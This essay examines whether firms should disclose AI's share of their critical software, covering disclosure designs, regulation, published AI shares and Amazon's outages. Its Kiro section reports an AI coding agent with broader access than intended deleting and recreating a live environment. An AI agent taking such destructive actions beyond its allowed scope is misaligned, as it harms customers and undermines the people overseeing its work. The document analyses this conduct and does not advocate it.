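# Should firms disclose to regulators and customers how much of their critical software AI writes?

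## What a disclosure of AI-written code would say, and to whom

Generative AI tools now write a large share of new software, including some of the software that keeps banks, hospitals and power companies running. Lawmakers have barely addressed whether firms should have to tell their regulators or customers how much of their software AI wrote. AI-written code means source code that a generative AI tool produced, whether or not a person later edited or reviewed it. A firm's AI share is the proportion of a stated body of code that is AI-written, by a stated method of counting. Both the body of code and the method need to be stated because 30% of the lines a company added last month is very different from 30% of everything it runs.

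### How code gets into a product

Programmers use AI in two main ways. A coding assistant works like autocomplete, suggesting the next line or block as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper 2025) gives GitHub Copilot as the familiar example. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a loop in which a large language model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, checks the results and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The person who set the goal may see nothing until the end. The distinction between assistants and agents is blurring, since Copilot now also has an agent mode.

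Code usually enters a product by the same route whether a person or an AI wrote it. Developers keep it in a repository, a shared store with a full history. A commit is one recorded set of changes to that store. According to the glossary of GitHub, the code-hosting service, each commit has an identifier and a short message describing the change. On most teams, before a commit enters the main code, its author opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues discuss and then accept or reject, often after automated tests have run. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an agent may produce single commits or an entire contribution, which human developers then inspect, refine and merge.

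It is getting harder to assume that a person has read AI-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studied cases in which one AI agent contributed the code and another reviewed it, though they note that a person may also have looked at it without leaving a trace in their data. *The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents supersede human inspection altogether. So a firm that discloses only that AI wrote a piece of code may be leaving out whether anybody read it, which is more useful to know.

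### Which software counts as critical

A disclosure mandate would need a test for which software it covers, because most people who worry about AI-written code aren't worried about its use in video games. Two official tests already exist, and they cover different software.

The American one comes from Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021 and which told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define critical software. NIST's definition turns on what a program is able to do inside a computer system. Software is critical if it, or a component it directly depends on, has at least one of five attributes:

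- it runs with elevated privileges or manages them;
- it has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources;
- it controls access to data or to industrial equipment;
- it performs a function critical to trust, such as a security check;
- it works outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

Operating systems, web browsers and firewalls all qualify.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms manage their technology, defines what is critical by business function. A "critical or important function", according to the definition reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 1 Article 3*, is one whose disruption would materially impair a firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services, or whose failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial services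 law. In April 2023 somebody asked the EU's insurance and pensions authority whether there is a detailed list of these functions, a question filed as EIOPA's *DORA001*. DORA contains no such list, and each firm has to work out its own.

The two tests can classify the same software differently. A program that calculates interest on every savings account may hold no special privileges, yet a bank could hardly function if it went wrong. A clerk's web browser meets the American test but matters much less. The European approach seems better suited to disclosure because people worry about the harm a failure does. Critical software will therefore mean software whose failure would seriously harm safety, essential services, financial stability or many customers.

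### Four things a firm could disclose

People who argue about "disclosure" of AI-written code often have different documents in mind. There are at least four, and a strong argument against one may not apply to another.

The simplest disclosure is a firm-wide AI share, one percentage for the whole company. Some technology companies already publish such a figure voluntarily, and a participant in the survey behind *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) suggested documenting a percentage for open-source projects too. Anyone can understand a percentage, so it suits the public and investors, and a regulator could collect it in confidence from every bank and compare. But it doesn't show where the AI-written code is. Suppose a bank runs ten million lines of code, and agents rewrote its whole payments module, 200,000 lines, last spring. That rewrite raises the firm-wide share by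 two percentage points, and nobody reading the figure could tell that the most sensitive part of the bank's software is entirely AI-written.

A component-level label solves that problem by marking each part of the software separately. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that companies keep a similar record internally by adding notes to the software bill of materials, the machine-readable list of a program's components. The notes would show whether and where developers used AI, by repository or module, and are meant to help with audits and incident response. A business customer could ask for the same notes under contract, and a regulator could ask for them in confidence. Publishing them seems less likely, since the list also shows how the company's software is built.

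The most detailed form of disclosure is a provenance record, kept during development, of which person or tool made each change. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and many strangers contribute to, have gone furthest in this. In June 2023 the Apache Software Foundation recommended that contributors add the phrase "Generated-by:" to the commit message when they used an AI tool. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) reports that the OpenInfra Foundation later adopted the same label, made it compulsory, had reviewers check it and added "Assisted-By:" for lighter use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that 137 (48.8%) require some disclosure. Most of the policies that specify what to disclose call for a description of how the contributor used AI, or the name of the tool. Only one calls for the AI-generated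 code itself.

Some projects distinguish degrees of AI involvement in their disclosures. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites a project with three levels: AI wrote the code and the contributor checked it, AI drafted it and the contributor changed it substantially, or the contributor led and AI offered suggestions at most. The definition of AI-written code given above would count both of the first two levels as AI-written, along with any suggestions the contributor accepted at the third. Anyone drafting a mandate would have to decide whether to keep the levels separate.

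The colleague reviewing a change is the first to read its provenance record. For closed commercial software, an auditor or regulator might inspect the record on request, but customers would rarely have the time or the right to do so.

The last design is a report of AI's role when something fails. A bank whose payments stop for six hours would tell its supervisor whether AI-written code contributed, and what review that code had received. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies listed in the United States use to announce significant events within four business days. Its examples include major service outages and errors that require widespread remedies for customers. The proposal is aimed more at failures of AI systems than at faulty code written by AI, but a question about the code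 would fit on the same form. The regulator would naturally receive the report first, in confidence while engineers are still looking for the cause. Affected customers and the public could receive it later.

A firm that keeps provenance records can add them up into component labels, and the labels into a firm-wide share. Apache's guidance describes a similar future step, in which release tools gather the tags into a single machine-readable file. But a firm that knows only its overall share cannot say which components AI wrote, and after an outage it would struggle to establish whether AI-written code was at fault.

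### The case for a mandate

No single author makes the whole case for compulsory disclosure of AI-written code, so readers have to piece it together from arguments for related proposals.

Disclosure could help supervisors find weaknesses that many firms share. If forty banks rely on the same two or three coding agents, a mistake that one agent often makes could be in all forty banks' software, and no bank could see the pattern from its own code alone. Kemper describes one such mistake. Coding tools sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist, and they tend to invent the same names repeatedly. An attacker can register one of those names and fill the package with malware, which AI-written programs may then download. A supervisor that collected disclosures from many firms could work out which were exposed, but only if the disclosures listed which tools wrote which components. Knowing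 only the percentage of AI-written code at each bank would be of almost no use for this.

Kemper says customers and regulators have an even harder time finding flaws from outside than developers do from inside, particularly when the source code is secret. The result is what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will not pay extra for good ones, so sellers have little reason to make them. Kemper does not propose a disclosure duty, but Strauss and colleagues do, for AI risk in general. They argue that disclosure supports a market of auditors, insurers and researchers, who reward well-run companies with cheaper capital and punish the rest. As evidence, they cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents, after which, they report, companies disclosed incidents faster and in more comparable form.

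Disclosure would also inform the firm's own managers, who would have to find out how much of their critical software AI writes before they could report it. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Companies Should Consider Requiring Internal Disclosure of AI Use*, argue that staff should say when AI produced a substantial part of an important document, because the company can then see where the tools help and where people need guidance. They write about documents, but their reasoning also applies fairly well to code.

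Disclosure also has limited experimental support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study of 28 developers, who could not reliably recognise AI-generated code unaided. When they knew that AI had generated the code, they searched and verified more, and they repaired it better. The snippets were short and the setting was artificial. More importantly, the people who benefited had the code and could fix it. The study therefore favours giving reviewers a provenance record, but it does not show whether a hospital's purchasing department would benefit from the same information.

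### The case against

Opponents tend to argue first that it matters little who wrote a piece of code. Jon Pickles, chair of the Travel Technology Initiative, told the travel-industry news site PhocusWire that programmers have long used auto-completion, templates, macros and automatic code checkers without having to declare them. Antoine Boatwright of the travel company Gray Dawes Group would rather track bugs and the ability to handle growth. Rajnish Kumar, co-founder of the online travel agency Ixigo, adds that writing code takes only 20% to 30% of a developer's time, with the rest going to design, testing and other work. All three were discussing whether companies should publish an AI share as a sign of productivity, not whether they should report it confidentially to a bank supervisor. Still, their point is a valid objection to any disclosure that records only authorship. Kemper, who is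 critical of careless AI coding, also holds that people should review and test all code before release, whatever its origin.

Outsiders can also hardly check such a disclosure. Machine-generated code has no stable visual signature, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes, and one pull request may mix a human framework, a generated core, generated tests and later human repairs. Even with the full history available, *Testing with Coding Agents* had to infer the presence of agents from the traces they left, so it describes its comparison group as primarily, rather than exclusively, human-authored. Kemper warns that a coding agent can write the compliance documents too, and that these may look plausible without reflecting reality.

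The most lasting objection is that the figure becomes nearly uninformative as AI use becomes universal. A warning label is useful only if it sets some code apart from the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that the extra effort a label demands of a reviewer may be acceptable when it marks occasional generated work. If one bank's share is 94% and another's is 97%, a supervisor learns almost nothing about which is safer, and a reviewer who finds the same tag on every commit will stop reading it. This objection nearly defeats the case for disclosing a firm-wide share, but it is weaker against a failure report, or a record that also shows which tool wrote the code and who checked it.

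Disclosure also has drawbacks. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, disclosure saves reviewers time but gives contributors more to fill in, and some contributors fear being treated differently. For firms, Pickles worries that investors or competitors may see a high share of AI-written code as a weakness, and that disclosing it invites questions about whether the AI copied someone else's licensed code.

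### What lawmakers have proposed

As of early December 2026, no law, bill or formal proposal has come to light that would place a general duty on firms to disclose how much of their critical software AI wrote. One could still turn up in the annual US defence bill, the US states, Britain or China. The closest measures all fall short of such a duty.

The EU came closest to writing such a rule, though by accident. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Source code is text, so the duty might have covered it, but in its July 2026 guidelines the European Commission (2026) excluded code and the comments programmers write in it. The Commission reasoned that the article exists to protect people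 from deception and manipulation, and that code is there for a computer to execute. That reasoning makes sense for a rule about deepfakes, but it has no bearing on whether a power company should know where its software came from. If the Commission had included code, the makers of coding tools would have had to mark their output at the source, which would have made provenance records far easier to keep.

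Bills in the US Congress address other kinds of disclosure. In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, not by the firms that use their tools. The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, reintroduced in the House in April, deals with watermarks and similar marks for AI-generated content. According to S&P Global, its strictest duties fall on AI application providers and large online platforms.

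In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, published a draft contract clause on AI that came closer to requiring disclosure of AI-written code. Contractors would have had 30 days from the award to identify any AI system they used in performing the contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Read literally, that could have included a programmer's coding assistant, though only in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase the draft didn't define. Contractors would not have had to report how much code the AI systems wrote.

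Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2026), in *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause*, still objected that contractors would have to track AI buried in ordinary business software, including some they might not know was there. GSA narrowed the clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version applies only where a large language model processes government data, and exempts uses "incidental" to what the government is buying. It also does not require contractors to hand over proprietary source code or trade secrets. GSA presented this text, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), as a draft for comment before any formal rulemaking.

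One group of contractors considered even that too loose. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that cautious officials would read "incidental" narrowly and apply the clause to routine internal uses of AI, such as "code assistance". It asked GSA for a bright-line test that would exclude such tools.

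## The AI shares that companies already publish

Several large technology companies voluntarily publish the share of their code that AI writes, while government contractors are asking officials to keep coding assistants out of a disclosure clause. The published figures are firm-wide percentages, but the companies count different things, and a company sometimes changes what it counts from one year to the next.

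### Google and Microsoft

Google has published figures for longer than most companies. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company (McKenna, 2024). In early 2025 he put the share at "well over 30%". Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives later figures of 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

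Google's description of its AI share has changed over time. According to PhocusWire, the early 2025 figure referred to code where people had accepted an AI's suggestions, which sounds like autocomplete. In February 2026 the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that coding agents wrote about 50% of "our code" and that engineers then reviewed it, Computer Weekly reported. She almost certainly meant new code, although "our code" taken literally would include everything Google runs, even code written long before coding agents existed. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the April wording as "AI-generated" and "approved by engineers". AI use at Google has clearly grown a lot, but some of the rise from 25% to 75% could come from a broader definition of what counts as AI-written. As reported, none of these statements specifies whether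 Google counts lines or whole changes, how it treats a suggestion that an engineer later rewrites, or what an engineer has to do before approving code.

Microsoft's figure is much less precise. In April 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code, and probably all of some projects, was "written by software". That phrase could include the conventional code generators that programmers used long before generative AI. Microsoft does not appear to have published a later company-wide figure.

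### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given more figures than anyone else, and they aren't entirely consistent. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams" and not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputed the claim, partly on the basis of conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines, meaning lines added to the shared code, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that are run once and thrown away.

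The same gap appeared in 2026. In January, Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said the share across the company was "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a lower official figure for May, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's leadership estimated more than 90% when scripts and experimental code were included.

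The most formal figure came on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic never defines a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code is used without human changes. It repeated both figures in an amended version a week later (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026).

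Those two numbers are hard to reconcile unless the true share is well above 90%. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025, so engineers wrote nearly all of their 2024 output themselves. If output is now 45 times as large and people write a tenth of it, each engineer must be writing four and a half times as much by hand as in 2024. That is implausible at a company whose engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for engineers' own output to have stayed level. Alternatively, the total may include files that neither Claude nor an engineer wrote in the ordinary sense. The 45-fold increase is also far larger than the eightfold increase on 2024 that Anthropic had reported for the second quarter of 2026. An investor cannot tell whether Anthropic's agents became far more productive over the summer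 or whether "code contributed" is a broader measure than the merged lines it used before.

### Measures other than a share of code

OpenAI chose not to give an AI share in *Research acceleration* (2026), its September report on how agents are changing its own research. It explains that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. It published measures of agent use instead. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

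OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A bank supervisor would probably find that more useful than a percentage of lines, since it gives some idea of how closely people were following the work. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. That would require companies to disclose the pace of AI research, but not the origin of anyone's critical software.

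Anthropic also publishes measures other than the share of code AI writes. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). By Anthropic's figures, Claude was writing over nine-tenths of the company's code at about the same time, so its share of the work depended on whether "work" meant writing code or running projects. Rajnish Kumar of the travel agency Ixigo prefers to measure how much of the whole engineering process AI handles or significantly speeds up, which he put at over 40% for his company in 2025.

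### One change, counted four ways

An invented example shows how much the counting method can change the AI share. A company has a system of 100,000 lines, all written by people. It asks an AI agent for a new feature, and the agent generates 8,000 lines. Engineers delete 3,000 of them, edit 1,000 of the remaining 5,000, and write another 500 by hand. The finished change adds 5,500 lines, bringing the system to 105,500.

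| What the company counts | Calculation | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All lines produced during the work | 8,000 of 8,500 | 94% |
| Lines kept in the finished change | 5,000 of 5,500 | 91% |
| Lines kept, with edited lines credited to people | 4,000 of 5,500 | 73% |
| Lines in the whole system | 5,000 of 105,500 | about 5% |

All four percentages are correct. The 91% figure follows the earlier definition of AI-written code, under which a line an AI produced stays AI-written after a person edits it. It is also the closest to Anthropic's figure for May, which covered merged code. The 94% figure includes 3,000 lines that the agent wrote and the engineers threw away, so it would be even higher if the agent had produced more discarded code.

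A company could also count changes instead of lines. Cherny did this when he wrote that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day, each written entirely by Claude. If the company in the example counts any change that an agent mostly wrote as AI-written, its AI share for the feature is 100%, even though people wrote 500 of the lines.

The bigger choice for a regulator is whether to ask for AI's share of new code or of the whole system. The share of new code shows how the company writes software now, while the whole-system share shows how much of the software it depends on was written by AI. A bank with a lot of old software might have agents write nearly all its new code and still report a low share of the whole system for years.

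### Who wants a high figure, and who wants a low one

Companies that publish an AI share mostly want it to be high. TechSpot calls boasting about it the new tech-firm "flex". John Morhous of Flight Centre Travel Group told PhocusWire that his company uses the number because it demonstrates a commitment to efficiency, which leads to greater shareholder value. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also sell AI coding tools, so a high figure gives them free advertising.

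The figure also supports Anthropic's central argument to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", in which each Claude model helps build the next. That plan would look odd if people still wrote most of the company's code. Redwood Research made a similar point a year earlier, arguing that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true and that AI progress was fast.

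The figures may still be accurate, but a company that can choose between 94% and 73% will probably choose 94%. Staff can also raise the number by having agents write large amounts of low-value code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Anthropic says it does not reward employees for lines of code, and it warns that its eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

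US securities law puts some limit on exaggeration. Strauss and colleagues describe a growing number of investor class actions over false or misleading statements about AI, with 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 as of October. The SEC has also brought cases over AI washing, or overstating one's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled clients about their use of AI. No known SEC case concerns a claim about the share of a company's code that AI writes.

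Such a case would be difficult to bring. The misstatement would have to be material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. Anthropic's AI share might well pass that test, given the company's business plan, but a supermarket chain's probably wouldn't. Somebody would then have to show that the number was wrong, which is hard when the company never defined what it was counting. The SEC does not settle the matter in advance either, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that the SEC has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy. Redwood Research advised Anthropic to publish the share in an official document, such as the system card that accompanies a new model, and to explain exactly how it measured the share. A precise claim is easier to prove false, so a company has more reason to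 get it right.

If disclosure were mandatory, companies would often have an incentive to report a low share instead. This is a fairly safe prediction, although no safety regulator appears to collect AI shares yet. A hospital supplier that expects a high share to bring extra inspections would report AI's share of the whole system, count edited lines as human-written, and leave out autocomplete. In the example above, the supplier could truthfully report 94% to its investors and 5% to its regulator.

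A firm could also lower its reported share by changing how its engineers work. Editing 1,000 lines was enough to lower the share from 91% to 73%. If the rule excluded every edited line, however small the edit, a program could reduce the reported share to zero by making a trivial change to each of the agent's lines. A regulator would therefore have to write the counting rule itself and require every firm to use it. Even then, it would need some way to check the result from outside.

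Anthropic may already feel both pressures. Evidence that Claude does most of the work may attract investors, but it also leads people to ask whether the company can still supervise what it is building. According to Europa Press, Anthropic warned in the amended prospectus that it could imminently reach the point its own safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

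### What the label is worth once most code is AI-written

Suppose a regulator solved all these problems and every component carried an honest yes/no label. Readers would still learn less from it as AI use spread. Information theory gives a way to measure the loss. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a fraction *p* of components is AI-written, the average information in the label, in bits, is

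H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

When AI writes 50% of the code, a label marking each piece as AI-written or human-written carries exactly 1 bit of information. At 75%, Google's latest figure for new code, the label carries 0.81 bits, the same as it did at 25%. That falls to 0.47 bits at 90%, about 0.29 at 95% and 0.08 at 99%, where a reader who always guessed "AI" would be right 99% of the time.

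This is an average, and the rare answer tells the reader more. When 95% of components are AI-written, learning that a particular one is not gives the reader 4.3 bits. If the label is kept at all, it may make more sense to mark the code that people wrote. The formula also measures only how uncertain readers were, not whether they should care. A full bit about something unrelated to failures is useless to a supervisor, and whether AI-written code fails more often is a separate question.

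The best reply to this objection is that AI-written code varies. A label could record which model and version wrote a component and how much review it received. In a system that is 95% AI-written, where four model versions wrote equal amounts and a person read half of what each produced, adding the version and review to the label raises its information from 0.29 bits to about 3.1.

Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their human colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. If they are right, a bank would want to know which of its software components date from the earlier period, and a plain "AI-written" label would not show this.

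The degree of review also varies, though perhaps not for much longer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have to choose what to read, so a record of their choices would be informative. But Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. If other firms do the same and their engineers stop reading most code, all code will be labelled "reviewed", and the label will need to specify whether the reviewer was a person.

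## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026

A company-wide AI share describes how a firm writes software from day to day, but people ask more specific questions about AI when software fails. Amazon's recent outages are probably the best-documented example. One service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed in December 2025, and Amazon's online shop failed several times in March 2026. The Financial Times linked both to AI tools, and Amazon publicly disputed both reports.

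### The Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in mainland China lost Cost Explorer, a service that shows their spending, for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, 20 February 2026). Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes this as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building and removing computing resources from a written template. This is routine on a test system, but on a live one it can leave customers without the service until the rebuild finishes.

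Two safeguards should have prevented this. A second person would normally approve such a change, but the engineers involved didn't need anyone's approval. By default, Kiro also asks for authorisation before it acts, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions.

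Amazon replied the same day with a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Amazon blamed user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It described the disruption as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had asked about it. Quinn objects that "one of 39 regions" understates the outage, because the service went down across AWS's whole mainland China partition. Amazon later added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

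The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that an older Amazon assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event hit a system elsewhere in Amazon. Other outlets soon reported the details less precisely. A Reuters story in The Standard, for example, placed both outages in December.

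### The shop outages

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their account pages. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained on the outage tracker Downdetector, and that Amazon at the time blamed "a software code deployment", meaning the release of new code to the live site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week.

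The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the outages and asked staff to attend, though attendance is normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted the briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a run of incidents with a "high blast radius", an engineer's term for a failure that spreads widely. The contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were not yet settled.

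Roytburg adds that somebody removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting took place. The Financial Times saw both versions.

Amazon published its own account on 11 March, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not specify which.

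| | Internal briefing note | Amazon's public statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Several months, going back to the third quarter | About a week |
| Pattern | A "trend of incidents" | "Separate, unrelated operational issues" |
| Role of AI | "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors | AI tools in one incident, AI-written code in none |
| Spread | "High blast radius" | One user error had a broader impact than it should have |

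Much of the contradiction is only apparent, because the note covers a longer period and an "AI-assisted change" is a much wider category than AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* takes the phrase to mean the use of AI in coding workflows, which would include an engineer asking a chatbot for advice. So it could be true both that no AI-written code failed that week, as Amazon said, and that AI tools had contributed to a run of incidents since the previous summer, as Treadwell's team said.

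Outsiders cannot tell whether the team deleted a guess that turned out to be wrong or something embarrassing. The first version shows that people close to the systems suspected a pattern, but it doesn't prove there was one. Amazon also weakens its own statement by calling the cause "unrelated to AI" and then describing an engineer who acted on an AI tool's bad advice. The best defence of that wording is that the engineer could have read the same outdated wiki without AI and made the same mistake.

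### The disputed sign-off rule

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described this as a rule already in force. Rogelberg reports that Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such approval, and in its 11 March statement the company called reports of new approval requirements false.

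The denial does not address what Treadwell wrote. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that he planned to add "controlled friction" to releases in the most critical parts of the shop. The most likely explanation is that he proposed a sign-off rule and Amazon then dropped or softened it, though nobody has confirmed this. The peer review that Amazon introduced after the Kiro incident is a separate measure. Amazon says it applies to engineers' access to live systems, regardless of their seniority or the tool they use.

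A rule that senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes would have required a form of disclosure inside Amazon, because the engineers would have needed to know which changes were AI-assisted.

### Faulty code, excessive access and wrong advice

Press accounts of these outages tend to conflate three ways AI can contribute to a failure. Each needs a different remedy, and only one involves faulty AI-written code.

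The most familiar kind of failure is a mistake in AI-written code that passes review and breaks the live system. Better testing might catch it. Neither of Amazon's disputes involves a confirmed example of this. The Kiro incident comes closest if Kiro wrote the CloudFormation template as well as running it, since a template is a kind of code. Even then, the damage came from deleting a live environment, which a flawless template would not have prevented.

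The Kiro incident is better described as a case of an agent with too much access. Kiro could have taken down Cost Explorer even if people had written every line of it. The remedy is to give agents narrower permissions and have a second person approve risky actions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But it went too far when it told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a "coincidence", because the outage required both the loose permissions and an agent that responded to a problem by deleting the environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but it means little unless Amazon was recording AI's role in every incident.

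In the third kind of failure, a person follows wrong advice from an AI. Amazon says this happened in one of the March incidents, though it didn't specify whether that was the six-hour outage. The AI tool didn't need to write code or touch any system, so the engineer's change may have looked like ordinary human work. Correcting the wiki would help, as would limiting how far one person's error can spread. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance.

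### Would disclosure have helped?

A mandate limited to critical software would probably have missed the Kiro incident, since customers don't urgently need the chart of their spending that they lost for 13 hours. The shop's checkout is more plausibly critical because its failure stopped many people from buying anything. But suppose a rule had covered both, and customers or a regulator had received all four disclosures described earlier.

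Disclosing the share of all Amazon's code written by AI would have been almost useless. Customers would have seen the same percentage before and after the outages, because deleting an environment or giving bad advice adds no AI-written code. It is hard to imagine a customer leaving AWS, or a regulator ordering an inspection, because of that number.

Amazon's senior engineers have doubts about measures of this kind. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls metrics such as AI adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, but says they correlate well with useful results for now. A regulator might have learned more from another figure that employees gave the Financial Times, a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. That target shows that Amazon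 was pushing adoption hard, which is a reason to ask whether the safeguards were keeping up.

Component labels would have been little more useful beforehand. A label on Cost Explorer would have described its source code but not who or what had permission to delete it. Shoppers would probably not have read a label on the shop's software, but it could have helped a regulator check Amazon's account afterwards. A label showing that the failed component contained no AI-written code would have supported that account. If 40% of the component was AI-written, the regulator would still have had to find out whether that code caused the fault.

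Amazon has since voluntarily published what amounts to a component label. In November 2026, Goldberg (2026) announced in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of AWS Emulator, a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. This is about the easiest case for disclosure, because the product is new, the answer is a round 100%, and the label helps to advertise what agents can do. A label for the shop's checkout would take far more work and would be much less flattering after an outage.

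A provenance record would have been more useful, but only if it covered actions as well as code, because a commit history might not include an agent deleting a live environment. Amazon's logs may also have listed the deletion under the engineer's name, if they treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer. Suppose the record had shown every action on a live system, the tool that carried it out, the permissions it used and who approved it. Customers would not have seen this record, but a regulator who inspected a sample in November 2025 might have noticed agents changing live systems without a second approval, and could have told Amazon to require one. Amazon itself introduced mandatory peer review after the outage, so this information could plausibly have changed a decision.

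After the March outages, the same record would have let a regulator check whether the failed releases contained AI-written code. It would have helped less with the wiki incident, where the bad advice might be saved only in the engineer's chat history.

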